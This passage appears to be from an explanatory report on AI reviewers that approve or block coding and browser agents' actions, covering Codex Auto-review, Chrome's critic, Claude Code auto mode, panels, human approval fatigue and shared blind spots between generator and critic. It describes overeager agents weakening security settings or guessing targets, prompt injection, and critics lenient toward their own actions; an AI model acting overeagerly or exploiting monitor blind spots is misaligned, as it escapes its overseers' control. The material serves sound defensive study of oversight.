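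Fixed rules decide some requests before any model reviews them. OpenAI (2026) describes how it uses such rules when running Codex internally, to let common harmless commands run outside the sandbox and to block particular dangerous ones.

If no rule applies, the software sends the request to a second Codex agent. This reviewer sees the exact action and a shortened transcript, which typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results. It doesn't see the agent's hidden reasoning. It can look up missing information as long as it changes nothing, but it rarely looks anything up.

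The reviewer approves or denies the action and gives a reason. After a denial, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by another route. It may continue only with a substantially safer alternative, such as using a component already on the machine. Otherwise it must stop and ask the developer. The software interrupts the agent if the reviewer denies three requests in a row, or 10 of the last 50, while the agent is working on one user message. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, the software instead carried out the latest proposal after three rejections.

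The developer can overrule a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry, taking the developer's approval into account, and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of denial. If the reviewer takes too long to answer, the software tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

### How likely must harm be before the reviewer blocks?

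Let c be the cost of wrongly blocking a sound action, H the cost of wrongly approving a harmful one, and p the probability that the proposed action is harmful. Blocking is a mistake only if the action was sound, so its expected cost is (1 − p)c. The expected cost of approving is pH. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p)c is less than pH, which means

p > c/(c + H).

If a wrong block wastes 10 minutes and a wrong approval leads to 990 minutes of repairs, the reviewer should block any action with more than a 1% chance of harm. If the repairs would take only 10 minutes, the threshold rises to 50%.

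Asking a person is a third option. If a question takes one minute and the person always answers correctly, the reviewer in the first example should approve when the chance of harm is below about 0.1%, block when it is above 90%, and ask in between. The middle range is this wide only if the person pays attention, and people often don't.

The threshold also depends on what happens after a denial. A denial that ends the agent's work makes c large. If the agent can usually find another acceptable way to continue, c is small and the reviewer can be stricter.

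Some designs apply the same confidence threshold to every action. *DeReAct*, a system described by Vohra, Chen and colleagues (2026), runs an action only if the critic accepts it with a confidence of at least 0.7. If that confidence were an accurate probability that the action is sound, the rule would allow up to a 30% chance of a mistake. This is reasonable when a mistake is about twice as bad as blocking a sound action, but far too lenient for deleting a database.

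#### Rare harms and frequent alarms

When harmful actions are rare, most of the actions that even a good reviewer blocks are harmless. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and the reviewer blocks 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 actions.

| | Harmful | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 100 | 99,900 |
| Blocked | 90 | 999 |
| Approved | 10 | 98,901 |

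Only 90 of the 1,089 blocks, or about 8%, are justified. With the time losses in the first example, the reviewer is still useful, because the unjustified blocks waste 9,990 minutes while the justified ones save 89,100. The threshold leads to the same conclusion, since an 8% chance of harm is well above 1%. But if each harmful action wasted only 90 minutes, the justified blocks would save 8,100 minutes, and the reviewer would waste more time than it saved.

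People may also lose patience with a reviewer that wrongly blocks about eleven actions for each one it rightly blocks. Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few harmful actions. Catching every harmful action would raise the share of justified blocks only to 9%, whereas cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

### Three commercial reviewers

#### Chrome's critic

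Google's Chrome browser has an agent, based on the company's Gemini models, that can click and type on websites. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) identifies the agent's main new danger as indirect prompt injection, in which text on a page, such as an advertisement or customer review, contains instructions to the agent that the user never gave.

One defence is a separate Gemini model called the User Alignment Critic. After the planning model chooses a step, the critic judges whether that step serves the user's stated goal. The critic sees only metadata about the action, not unfiltered web content, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. If it vetoes the step, the planner receives feedback and can try another plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

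The protection leaves the critic with less context. If a customer asks to cancel an order for a lamp and the agent selects the order for a desk, the critic can check that a cancellation fits the request, but it can't detect the mistake unless the metadata identifies the item.

Chrome therefore doesn't leave every decision to the critic. The browser asks the user before the agent opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The agent also tries to pause before purchases, payments and messages. Google's announcement doesn't give the critic's catch rate or false alarm rate.

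#### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026 for users who were tired of constant approval requests but didn't want to give Codex unlimited access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and denies seven. After four of the denials, the agent continues by a safer route. After the other three, it stops and asks the user, who is therefore interrupted three times instead of 720.

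The sandbox also makes blocks more likely to be justified. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 actions are harmful and all 10 are among the 720. With a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the reviewer would block nine harmful actions and about seven sound ones, so 56% of its blocks would be justified. The sandbox must prevent harm by itself, because the reviewer doesn't check what happens inside it.

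The illustration doesn't show how much harm Auto-review prevents. In a sample of requests that users had approved, the reviewer approved 99.1%. If all of those requests were sound, its false alarm rate was 0.9%. At that rate, it would deny six or seven of the 720 actions even if none were harmful, which is about the same as the seven denials in the illustration. But users sometimes approve things they shouldn't, so some of the denials may be correct.

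OpenAI measured the reviewer's catch rate on artificial cases. The reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes further than the user wanted, for example by weakening a security setting. It caught 99.3% of prompt-injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. It caught 90.2% of prompt-injection cases overall, though Trębacz and colleagues think most of the ones it missed weren't serious enough to block. The reviewer was GPT-5.4 with little reasoning, and more powerful models did better.

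Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review does not guarantee security and does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent. They recommend other methods for that danger, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

#### Claude Code auto mode

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar reviewer called auto mode, which began as a research preview for teams (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on the main individual and team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In late October, Anthropic announced that it would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans.

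Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three levels of control. The agent can read and search files without review. It can also edit files inside the project without review, because the developer can inspect and reverse those edits. A classifier, a model that only allows or blocks actions, checks everything else, including commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

The classifier originally saw only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad action, and tool results because they may contain hostile instructions. In tests, adding both made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. A version that saw only tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

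If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, a classifier that doesn't see tool results can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a search or made it up. In an incident at Anthropic, an agent picked the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to somebody else. The classifier's rules now block such a guess because the user hasn't named the target.

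Newer versions give the classifier some facts about the environment the agent is working in, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved changes. The software supplies these facts directly, so they don't depend on the agent's account.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reviews the action again, writing out its reasoning, and may allow it. The table shows Anthropic's results for each arrangement.

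| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Reasoning removed about 95% of the false alarms but let more harmful actions through. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed change isn't permission to overwrite its history.

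As with Codex, the agent can look for a safer route after a denial. The software passes the decision to a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the session if nobody is present.

#### Comparing the three

| | Chrome's critic | Codex Auto-review | Claude Code auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions under review | Every proposed action | Requests to leave the sandbox | Actions that fixed rules don't already allow |
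| What the reviewer sees | Metadata about the action | Shortened transcript with tool results | User messages, tool calls and some facts about the environment |
| Repeated denials | Planner can return control to the user | Stop after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 | Person decides after 3 in a row or 20 in a session |
| Maker's catch rate for overeager actions | None published | 90.3%, artificial cases | 83%, real cases |

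The two catch rates come from different cases, so they don't show which reviewer is better. Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. When GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex, the attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review. The reviewer therefore stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

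No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models had succeeded only 0.09% of the time without a reviewer, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. OpenAI also released a newer version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

### Panels and escalation

A developer can have several reviewers vote on each action. Suppose each of three reviewers catches 60% of harmful actions and rejects 10% of sound ones, and their mistakes are independent. If any one can block an action, together they catch 93.6% of harmful actions but reject 27.1% of sound ones. If two must agree, they catch 64.8% and reject only 2.8%. The developer can therefore choose a voting rule that favours safety or convenience. However, real reviewers often make the same mistakes, and voting then helps less.

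Paimon, a system that simulates materials atom by atom, uses such a panel (Park, Chung and colleagues, 2026, *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*). Depending on the agent, the panel votes before the agent submits a computing job or before it declares a subtask finished. The verdict is Pass, Fail or Revise, and Revise comes with feedback.

The panel looks mainly for silent errors, which produce believable but wrong results. For example, if a simulation should advance in steps of 2 femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second), a step of 3 can make the physics wrong without any visible sign, whereas a step of 10 makes the simulation crash. In most of their tests, Park and colleagues used a stronger model for the critics than for the agent, because the agent can't correct bad advice.

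A vote can also discard an important warning that only one reviewer raised. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes two ways to combine findings in automated code review. The cheapest service has four reviewers vote. The more expensive ones use three or eight reviewers and give their findings to another model, which can inspect the rest of the program and drop warnings that turn out to be false.

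Escalation rules specify when a model's verdict isn't enough. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture for Traceable, Risk-Aware Human-AI Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for machining aircraft parts in which a critic checks whether a recommendation is physically plausible, stays within safety limits and has traceable evidence. If the critic can't verify the recommendation, it goes back for more work or to an engineer. Even an accepted recommendation needs human approval before machining starts.

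Anthropic's Claude Code team requires more human approvals for riskier changes to its own software. The team aims to spend as little human time on review as it can without increasing reversals or incidents (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*). According to *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, on the Japanese technology site @IT, a classifier labels each change as low, medium or high risk, which requires zero, one or two human approvals respectively. A second classifier can require human review even when the label doesn't. From June to September 2026, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that the team later reversed fell by over 40%. Nobody ran the old process alongside the new one, so other improvements may explain part of these results.

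Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that Anthropic sells a version of this approval system and advises most customers to start it in observe-only mode. The reviewer's verdicts have no effect in this mode, so a firm can compare them with its staff's decisions and estimate the false alarm rate before the reviewer holds up any work. The firm learns less about the catch rate, because harmful changes are rare and staff miss some of them too.

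### Does review improve an agent's work?

Makers of reviewers mostly report how well their products classify actions, but it matters more to customers whether the agent completes more tasks correctly. Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) tested this at Apple in *Reinforced Agent*, using a GPT-4o agent. A reviewer checked each proposed tool call and, if it found an error, sent the agent feedback, for up to five rounds. In simulated customer-service conversations, with GPT-4o also as the reviewer, the average success rate rose from 48.7% to 55.8%.

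| | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 42.0% | 62.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% |
| Reviewer | 40.7% | 62.6% | 64.0% | 55.8% |

The whole gain came from telecom. A reviewer prompt with more detailed instructions for these conversations did worse, at 52.9%, so adding criteria doesn't always help.

The reviewer also changed the kinds of mistakes the agent made. Policy violations fell from 31% to 18% of failures, while overly talkative replies rose from 10% to 27%. Failures also became less common overall. If these shares apply to the averages in the table, policy violations fell from about 16% to 8% of all conversations, and overly talkative replies rose from about 5% to 12%. The reviewer often objected when the agent made a correct tool call without also writing to the user, and the agent responded by adding text.

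The same problem had appeared in tests with single requests. The reviewer marked valid tool calls as incomplete because they didn't include results, although the calls hadn't run yet. This caused unnecessary rounds in 23% of cases. After Ta and colleagues told the reviewer that a tool call on its own is a complete response, the figure fell to 8%.

#### A ratio of three to one

Ta and colleagues report that their best reviewer on single requests, a reasoning model called o3-mini, helped about three times as often as it harmed. It corrected 36.8% of the agent's errors and spoiled 11.7% of its correct responses. If these figures are a repair rate and a damage rate, the ratio is much too low. The agent was right 90.9% of the time when a suitable tool was available, and by the break-even formula review then helps only if the repair rate is about ten times the damage rate. The expected change would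 be

0.091 × 36.8 − 0.909 × 11.7 = −7.3 points.

Yet accuracy in the experiment rose by 0.9 points, to 91.8%.

The section that defines the paper's measures instead describes both figures as shares of all test cases. That can't be right either, because the reviewer can't have corrected errors in 36.8% of cases if the agent was wrong in only 9.1%. Even on requests with no suitable tool, the agent was wrong only 15.1% of the time, which is also less than 36.8%.

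Although the paper doesn't define them this way, the figures may be shares of the cases in which the reviewer objected. In that case, any ratio above one to one would mean a net gain, and a small overall gain would make sense if the reviewer seldom objected. The reported accuracy scores are better evidence than the ratio, which a developer can't use to predict whether the same reviewer would help another agent.

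#### Stronger agents gain less

The break-even condition suggests that review should help less as agents improve, and Vohra and colleagues found this pattern. Their critic, Claude Haiku 4.5, checked whether actions were safe, correctly formed and consistent with the task's explicit requirements, but not whether they were good strategy. The table shows how many percentage points the critic added without the rest of the DeReAct system.

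| Agent model | Research questions | Programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | +0.7 | +6.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1.2 | +2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −2.2 | +0.2 |

The fall of 2.2 points may be chance. The critic rejected only 0.1% of that agent's actions, and there were only 165 questions.

DeReAct has a second gate that runs when the agent says it has finished. A separate model keeps a record of what the tool results have established and rejects a final answer that this record doesn't support. With Qwen, this gate rejected more than 90% of final answers on both research questions and programming tasks. It raised accuracy by 4.9 points on the research questions but lowered it by 3.5 points on the programming tasks, so a high rejection rate doesn't show that a reviewer is useful. On programming tasks, the record-keeping model often failed to record the evidence accurately.

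#### Tossing a coin at each tool call

Records of ordinary use can be misleading about the effect of review. If a shop reviews only complicated requests, reviewed conversations will fail more often than others, and the reviewer will seem to cause the failures. Sawarni and colleagues avoid this by randomly choosing whether each tool call the agent proposes goes to the reviewer or runs directly. Because each call is randomized separately, one conversation provides evidence about several decisions.

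The researchers measure the effect of reviewing cancellations by comparing conversations in which a proposed cancellation went to review with those in which it ran directly. The outcome is whether the agent completes the customer's whole task, including the steps after the review. If a correction saves the order but confuses the agent two steps later, this measure reflects both effects.

In the retail tests, the benefit of review differed by tool. For the GPT-5 nano agent, review helped with cancellations, changes to items and identifying customers, but the results for changing payment methods and searching the catalogue were inconclusive. For the Claude Haiku 5.5 agent, reviewing read-only calls had almost no effect on average, but reviewing the ones that looked up account details helped. A developer who saw only the average might have stopped reviewing read-only calls altogether.

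The researchers also used 2,280 randomised conversations to estimate the effect of having the software review every call of one kind and no others. They did this for nine kinds of call, then checked the estimates by running each policy 456 times. Both methods gave positive estimates for all nine. Reusing the randomised conversations takes less computation, but it depends on assumptions about how the benefit of review varies with what has already happened.

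On simulated phone tasks, reviewing all calls that involved time and calculations raised GPT-5 nano's score by 1.8 points, a gain that could be due to chance. Reviewing only calls that turned a date and time into a computer timestamp raised it by 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 12.6. But the study compared 49 groups of calls, so two or three of those intervals would be expected to exclude zero even if review had no effect. Sawarni and colleagues therefore recommend testing promising groups again in a separate experiment.

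Both agents were small models, and the reviewer, GPT-6 Luna, could replace a bad call with its own. Some of the benefit may therefore come from a better model doing part of the work. The researchers don't know whether stronger agents would gain less or would need review at different points.

### Delay, expense and fatigue

In Ta and colleagues' experiments, review increased the average time for a single request from 1.3 seconds to 7.9, and the time for a full customer-service conversation from 159 seconds to 384. The relative delay was smaller for the conversation because it already involved many steps, but a customer would still notice almost four extra minutes. Auto mode's fast first check avoids much of this delay because the slower reasoning runs only for actions that the check flags.

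More thorough panels cost much more. At GitHub, the median code review by four voting models took about four minutes and cost $0.19, while the version with eight reviewers took 12 minutes and cost $7.90. GitHub estimated that the four-model version caught 57% of problems and the eight-reviewer version 67%. Paying $7.90 may be reasonable for a final check of a large change, but not for each of the hundreds of actions an agent takes in a day. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it stopped charging customers on its main plans for the classifier's computing, so they no longer have a financial reason to turn it off.

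Human approval has its own weaknesses. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, and by June 2026 a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. To test how carefully people read the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

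The testers caught only six dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so adding an inattentive person to the automatic reviewer would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, and developers may be more careful when their own data is at risk.

Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker than a randomised one because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The harm ratings also came from a model.

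Asking a person about an action helps much less if that person is inattentive. In the earlier example, the action has a 5% chance of causing 990 minutes of damage. The expected loss is 49.5 minutes if the reviewer approves the action, 9.5 if it blocks it, and one if it asks a perfectly reliable person. If that person catches only 13.6% of harmful actions, the expected loss from asking rises to about 44 minutes, which is almost as bad as approving.

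People look more carefully at some requests than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but the difference suggests that it is better to save human attention for a few important decisions. OpenAI likewise advises users who get too many routine requests to adjust the sandbox to cover their normal work instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

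Some users of auto mode already divide the work this way. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who checks each action himself when the agent works on live systems. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro reads code reviews before the agent sends them to colleagues, and a manager at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve emails or messages to other people.

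## When the critic shares the generator's blind spots

A panel of reviewers that all overlook the same harmful actions is no better than one of them. Likewise, a critic can do well on average and still be useless against errors caused by a blind spot it shares with the generator. Engineers studied this problem in ordinary software in the 1980s, and their analysis also applies to language models.

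### Programs written by separate teams

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each result. This protects against faults only if the versions seldom fail on the same inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this condition in a study published in 1986. Students at two American universities followed the same specification but worked separately to write 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million test inputs.

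The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and on average a program failed on about 0.07% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake. Others had made different mistakes that showed up on the same inputs, because some cases were hard to handle however the program was written.

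A year earlier, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a model that explains why separate work isn't enough. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. It is low for easy inputs and high for hard ones. Two teams that work separately fail independently on any one input, so the chance that both fail on it is θ². Averaged over all inputs,

chance that both fail = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

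The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. The two versions fail independently overall only if the variance is zero, which requires every input to be equally hard.

Suppose two versions each have a 1% chance of failing on an easy input and a 46% chance on a hard one, and that 80% of inputs are easy and 20% are hard. Each version's average failure rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 46% = 10%, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on 1% of inputs. But the true figure is 0.8 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.46², or about 4.2%, because a failure by one version is evidence that the input is hard. Hard inputs account for 92% of failures, so when one version fails, the other's chance of failing rises from 10% to 42%.

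In this model, two versions can never do better than independence, because a variance can't be negative. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately different methods can. If the teams use different methods, each method has its own θ for each input, and

chance that both fail = (mean of θ for A) × (mean of θ for B) + covariance of the two.

The covariance is negative if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The table pairs the version from the example with three possible partners, each failing on 10% of inputs.

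| Partner | Failure rate on the 80% | Failure rate on the 20% | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same method | 1% | 46% | 4.24% |
| Equally reliable everywhere | 10% | 10% | 1.00% |
| Different weak points | 12% | 2% | 0.28% |

A critic's average accuracy matters less than its accuracy on the cases that the generator gets wrong. For example, a language model might understand "the one from last week" but confuse two long order numbers. Ordinary code can't interpret the phrase, but it compares the numbers perfectly, so the two together can do better than two equally accurate language models.

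Language models can also share failures for reasons that have little to do with how hard a question is. The critic may be reviewing its own words in the conversation where it wrote them. It may have the same weights as the generator (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds). Or it may be a different model that learned from much the same text. The cause matters because a developer can remove the conversation with one line of code but can't so easily change what a model has learned.

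### Errors in the model's own turn

Chat software divides a conversation into turns and labels each as the user's or the model's. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) used these labels to present the same error to a model in two ways. In one example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals. The first version starts the model's own turn with the wrong answer, 3, and the model continues from there. The second puts the wrong answer in the user's message, and the model writes a new reply. The model corrected the error in the user's message, so it had the knowledge to correct the same error in its own turn, but there it ended the turn without comment.

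Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's turn) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's turn).

The blind spot is the percentage drop in a model's success rate when an error is its own rather than a user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models that weren't trained to reason at length was 64.5%, meaning that in their own turns they failed to correct about two-thirds of the errors they could correct when a user made them. The errors ranged from trivial ones to mistakes in multi-step solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

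These errors were planted, so the figure doesn't show how often models overlook correctable mistakes in ordinary use. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these were presented in the user's turn, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. That is a lower bound on the share they knew enough to fix, but it suggests that moving an error to the user's turn isn't enough to get most real errors corrected. The experiment also differs from self-critique because it measures whether a model notices an error without being asked to check.

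Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In most of the ordinary training datasets he examined, the typical example contains no correction words, such as "Wait" or "However". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 correction words in the first and 170 in the second. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from the first, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Models trained to reason at length had almost no blind spot.

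Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B's accuracy after its own errors rose from 4.5% to 79.3%, compared with 89.4% with reasoning on. But the benchmark contains only wrong answers, so it measures how often a model corrects errors but not how often it changes right answers to wrong ones. A prompt that makes a model reconsider every answer could still fail the break-even test on a generator that is usually right.

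#### Lenient ratings

An agent's reviewer is more often asked to rate an action than to continue from an error. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate actions. The models rated the same action in a fresh context, where it appeared in the user's turn, and as a follow-up in the conversation, where it appeared in their own earlier turn. They tended to rate the action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn.

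Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the disclosure appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction occurred but were five to ten times rarer. In one coding test, a model was five times more likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions hidden in the code.

Leniency raised the scores of faulty code more than those of sound code, so a developer couldn't fully correct for it by demanding a higher score. In a fresh context, a correct patch had a 99% chance of scoring higher than a faulty one. The figure fell to 92% when the model rated a patch from its previous turn and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in one response.

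Simply telling the model that it had written the code made little difference to its leniency. Where the action appeared in the conversation mattered much more. The leniency was strongest when the model had just generated the action itself, and much weaker or absent when another model or a person had. Testing a critic on a fixed set of examples can therefore mislead developers, because a critic that looks fair on other models' code may still be lenient towards its own.

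More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the leniency. This seems to conflict with Tsui's result for reasoning models, but the tasks were different. Tsui's models were partway through a problem with a checkable answer, and their training had rewarded them for getting such problems right. Khullar and colleagues' models were scoring something already finished. Learning to correct a calculation may do little to teach a model to judge its own past actions strictly.

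All of this can happen without any intention to deceive, though a critic might also side with its generator deliberately.

### The same model in a fresh context

A fresh context removes the conversation and the labels, but the critic still has the generator's weights. In the medical-image tests described earlier, Jin and colleagues found that six models usually accepted their own wrong answers even in a fresh context. But a critic that approves nearly everything would do the same, so this alone doesn't prove that a model is worse at catching its own errors than other errors.

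To separate the two, they had each of the six models judge wrong answers from all six, without saying which model had written each answer. This produced 122,364 judgements. Their statistical analysis controlled for how permissive each critic was in general and how easy each generator's errors were to accept. Every model was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher.

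Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a critic accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, its odds of acceptance are 1.5. If the odds are 2.3 times as high for its own wrong answers, it accepts about 78% of them. If they are 8.5 times as high, it accepts about 93%.

#### Self-preference and shared errors

Models may also favour their own answers whether right or wrong, a tendency known as self-preference. Panickssery and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 can recognise its own text and that this ability is linked to preferring it. Wataoka and colleagues suggested a simpler mechanism, in which a model gives higher scores to text that is more predictable to it, as its own text usually is. Some self-preference is harmless, since a strong model's answers may deserve the preference, but it does damage when the model gives extra approval to its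 own wrong answers.

Jin and colleagues checked for this with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On average, the six models' preference for their own answers was 7.1 percentage points stronger when those answers were wrong (95% interval 2.2 to 12.0). That supports the idea of shared errors, but the models differed widely. Gemma's preference was 26 points stronger for wrong answers, while MedGemma's was about equally strong for both. MedGemma also had the highest odds ratio, 8.5, so a model's large bias towards its own errors can be mostly ordinary self-preference.

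Shared errors are easier to see when the critic answers the question without seeing the original answer. When the models solved a question again, they mostly repeated their errors. In an analysis of 1,503 wrong answers, only about 8% of the new answers were correct. A critic that rejects answers that disagree with its own attempt can't catch an error it repeats, even if the original answer is hidden from it.

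Repeated review also corrected few of the errors. In a loop of up to five turns, a model revised its answer using its own verdict and explanation. Depending on the question set, between 67% and 96% of initially wrong answers ended up wrong but approved, and no more than 5.9% ended up right. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

These models are small, and the questions seem unusually hard to check. In a sample comparison, models accepted 22 to 34 percentage points more of their wrong answers on medical images than on ordinary ones. The problem therefore won't be the same size in a large model that reviews text. But the mechanism isn't specific to medicine, because a model that can't tell one shadow from another isn't helped by a second look at the same picture with the same weights.

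### Different models, similar mistakes

A critic from another company doesn't share the generator's weights, but much of their training is still the same. Companies collect text from the same websites, books and code repositories, and some train their models on the output of other models. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

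The effect on review depends on how the critic works. Suppose it answers each question itself and rejects answers that differ from its own. In the example from Eckhardt and Lee's model, such a critic is wrong on 42% of the questions that the generator gets wrong. If it picks the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it accepts about 25% of the generator's errors and catches the other 75%. If its wrong answers were random, it would accept 14%. The critic can thus catch errors even on questions that both models get wrong, because their wrong answers can differ. But it also rejects the generator's right answers when it is wrong itself, which happens on 6% of them in this example.

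Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two good models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what their accuracy would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Their version uses the probabilities that models give to each option, but a simpler one shows the idea. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they should agree on 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 65% of questions. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is about 0.28, where 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 means complete agreement.

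Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for differences in ability. They also found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models improve. If that continues, choosing a critic from another company will provide less protection against shared blind spots.

Part of this trend may come from the questions instead of the training. As models improve, they stop failing on easy questions, so their remaining errors concentrate on hard ones, where every model may choose the same wrong option. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts shared errors even among AI systems with nothing in common. The critic still fails where the generator does, but collecting more varied training data wouldn't fix errors that arise this way.

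### A stronger generator with the same critic

A critic can also miss more errors because the generator has improved. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied cascades, in which a cheap model answers every question and a more expensive one checks the answers and replaces those it rejects. They had GPT-4o mini check answers to school maths problems from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, without access to the correct results. It accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), and 55% of those from a model with 14 billion. There was no clear further change above 7 billion parameters.

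Rajput and colleagues attribute this to stronger models making subtler and more convincing errors. That is plausible, but the two models also got different questions wrong. The small model fails on many easy problems, where the critic can spot an error immediately, while the large one fails mainly on problems that are probably hard for the critic too.

A made-up example shows that the mix of questions could produce the whole effect. Suppose a critic misses 5% of errors on easy questions and 60% on hard ones, and 80 of every 100 questions are easy. A weak generator gets 32 easy and 16 hard questions wrong, and the critic misses about 11 of its 48 errors, or 23%. A strong generator gets 0.8 easy and 9.2 hard questions wrong on average, and the critic misses about 5.6 of its 10 errors, or 56%. Even so, only about half as many errors get through. A falling catch rate means that the critic is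 contributing less, but users don't necessarily receive more wrong answers.

To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to compare weak and strong models' wrong answers to the same questions. Under either explanation, a critic's catch rate on last year's generator is weak evidence of its catch rate on this year's.

#### Buying a better critic

A stronger critic catches more errors. On harder competition problems answered by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini accepted between 5% and 9%. However, GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong. If it caught 95% of the errors, then out of every 100 answers it rejected about 37 wrong ones and 9 correct ones. Those 9 are about 15% of all the correct answers.

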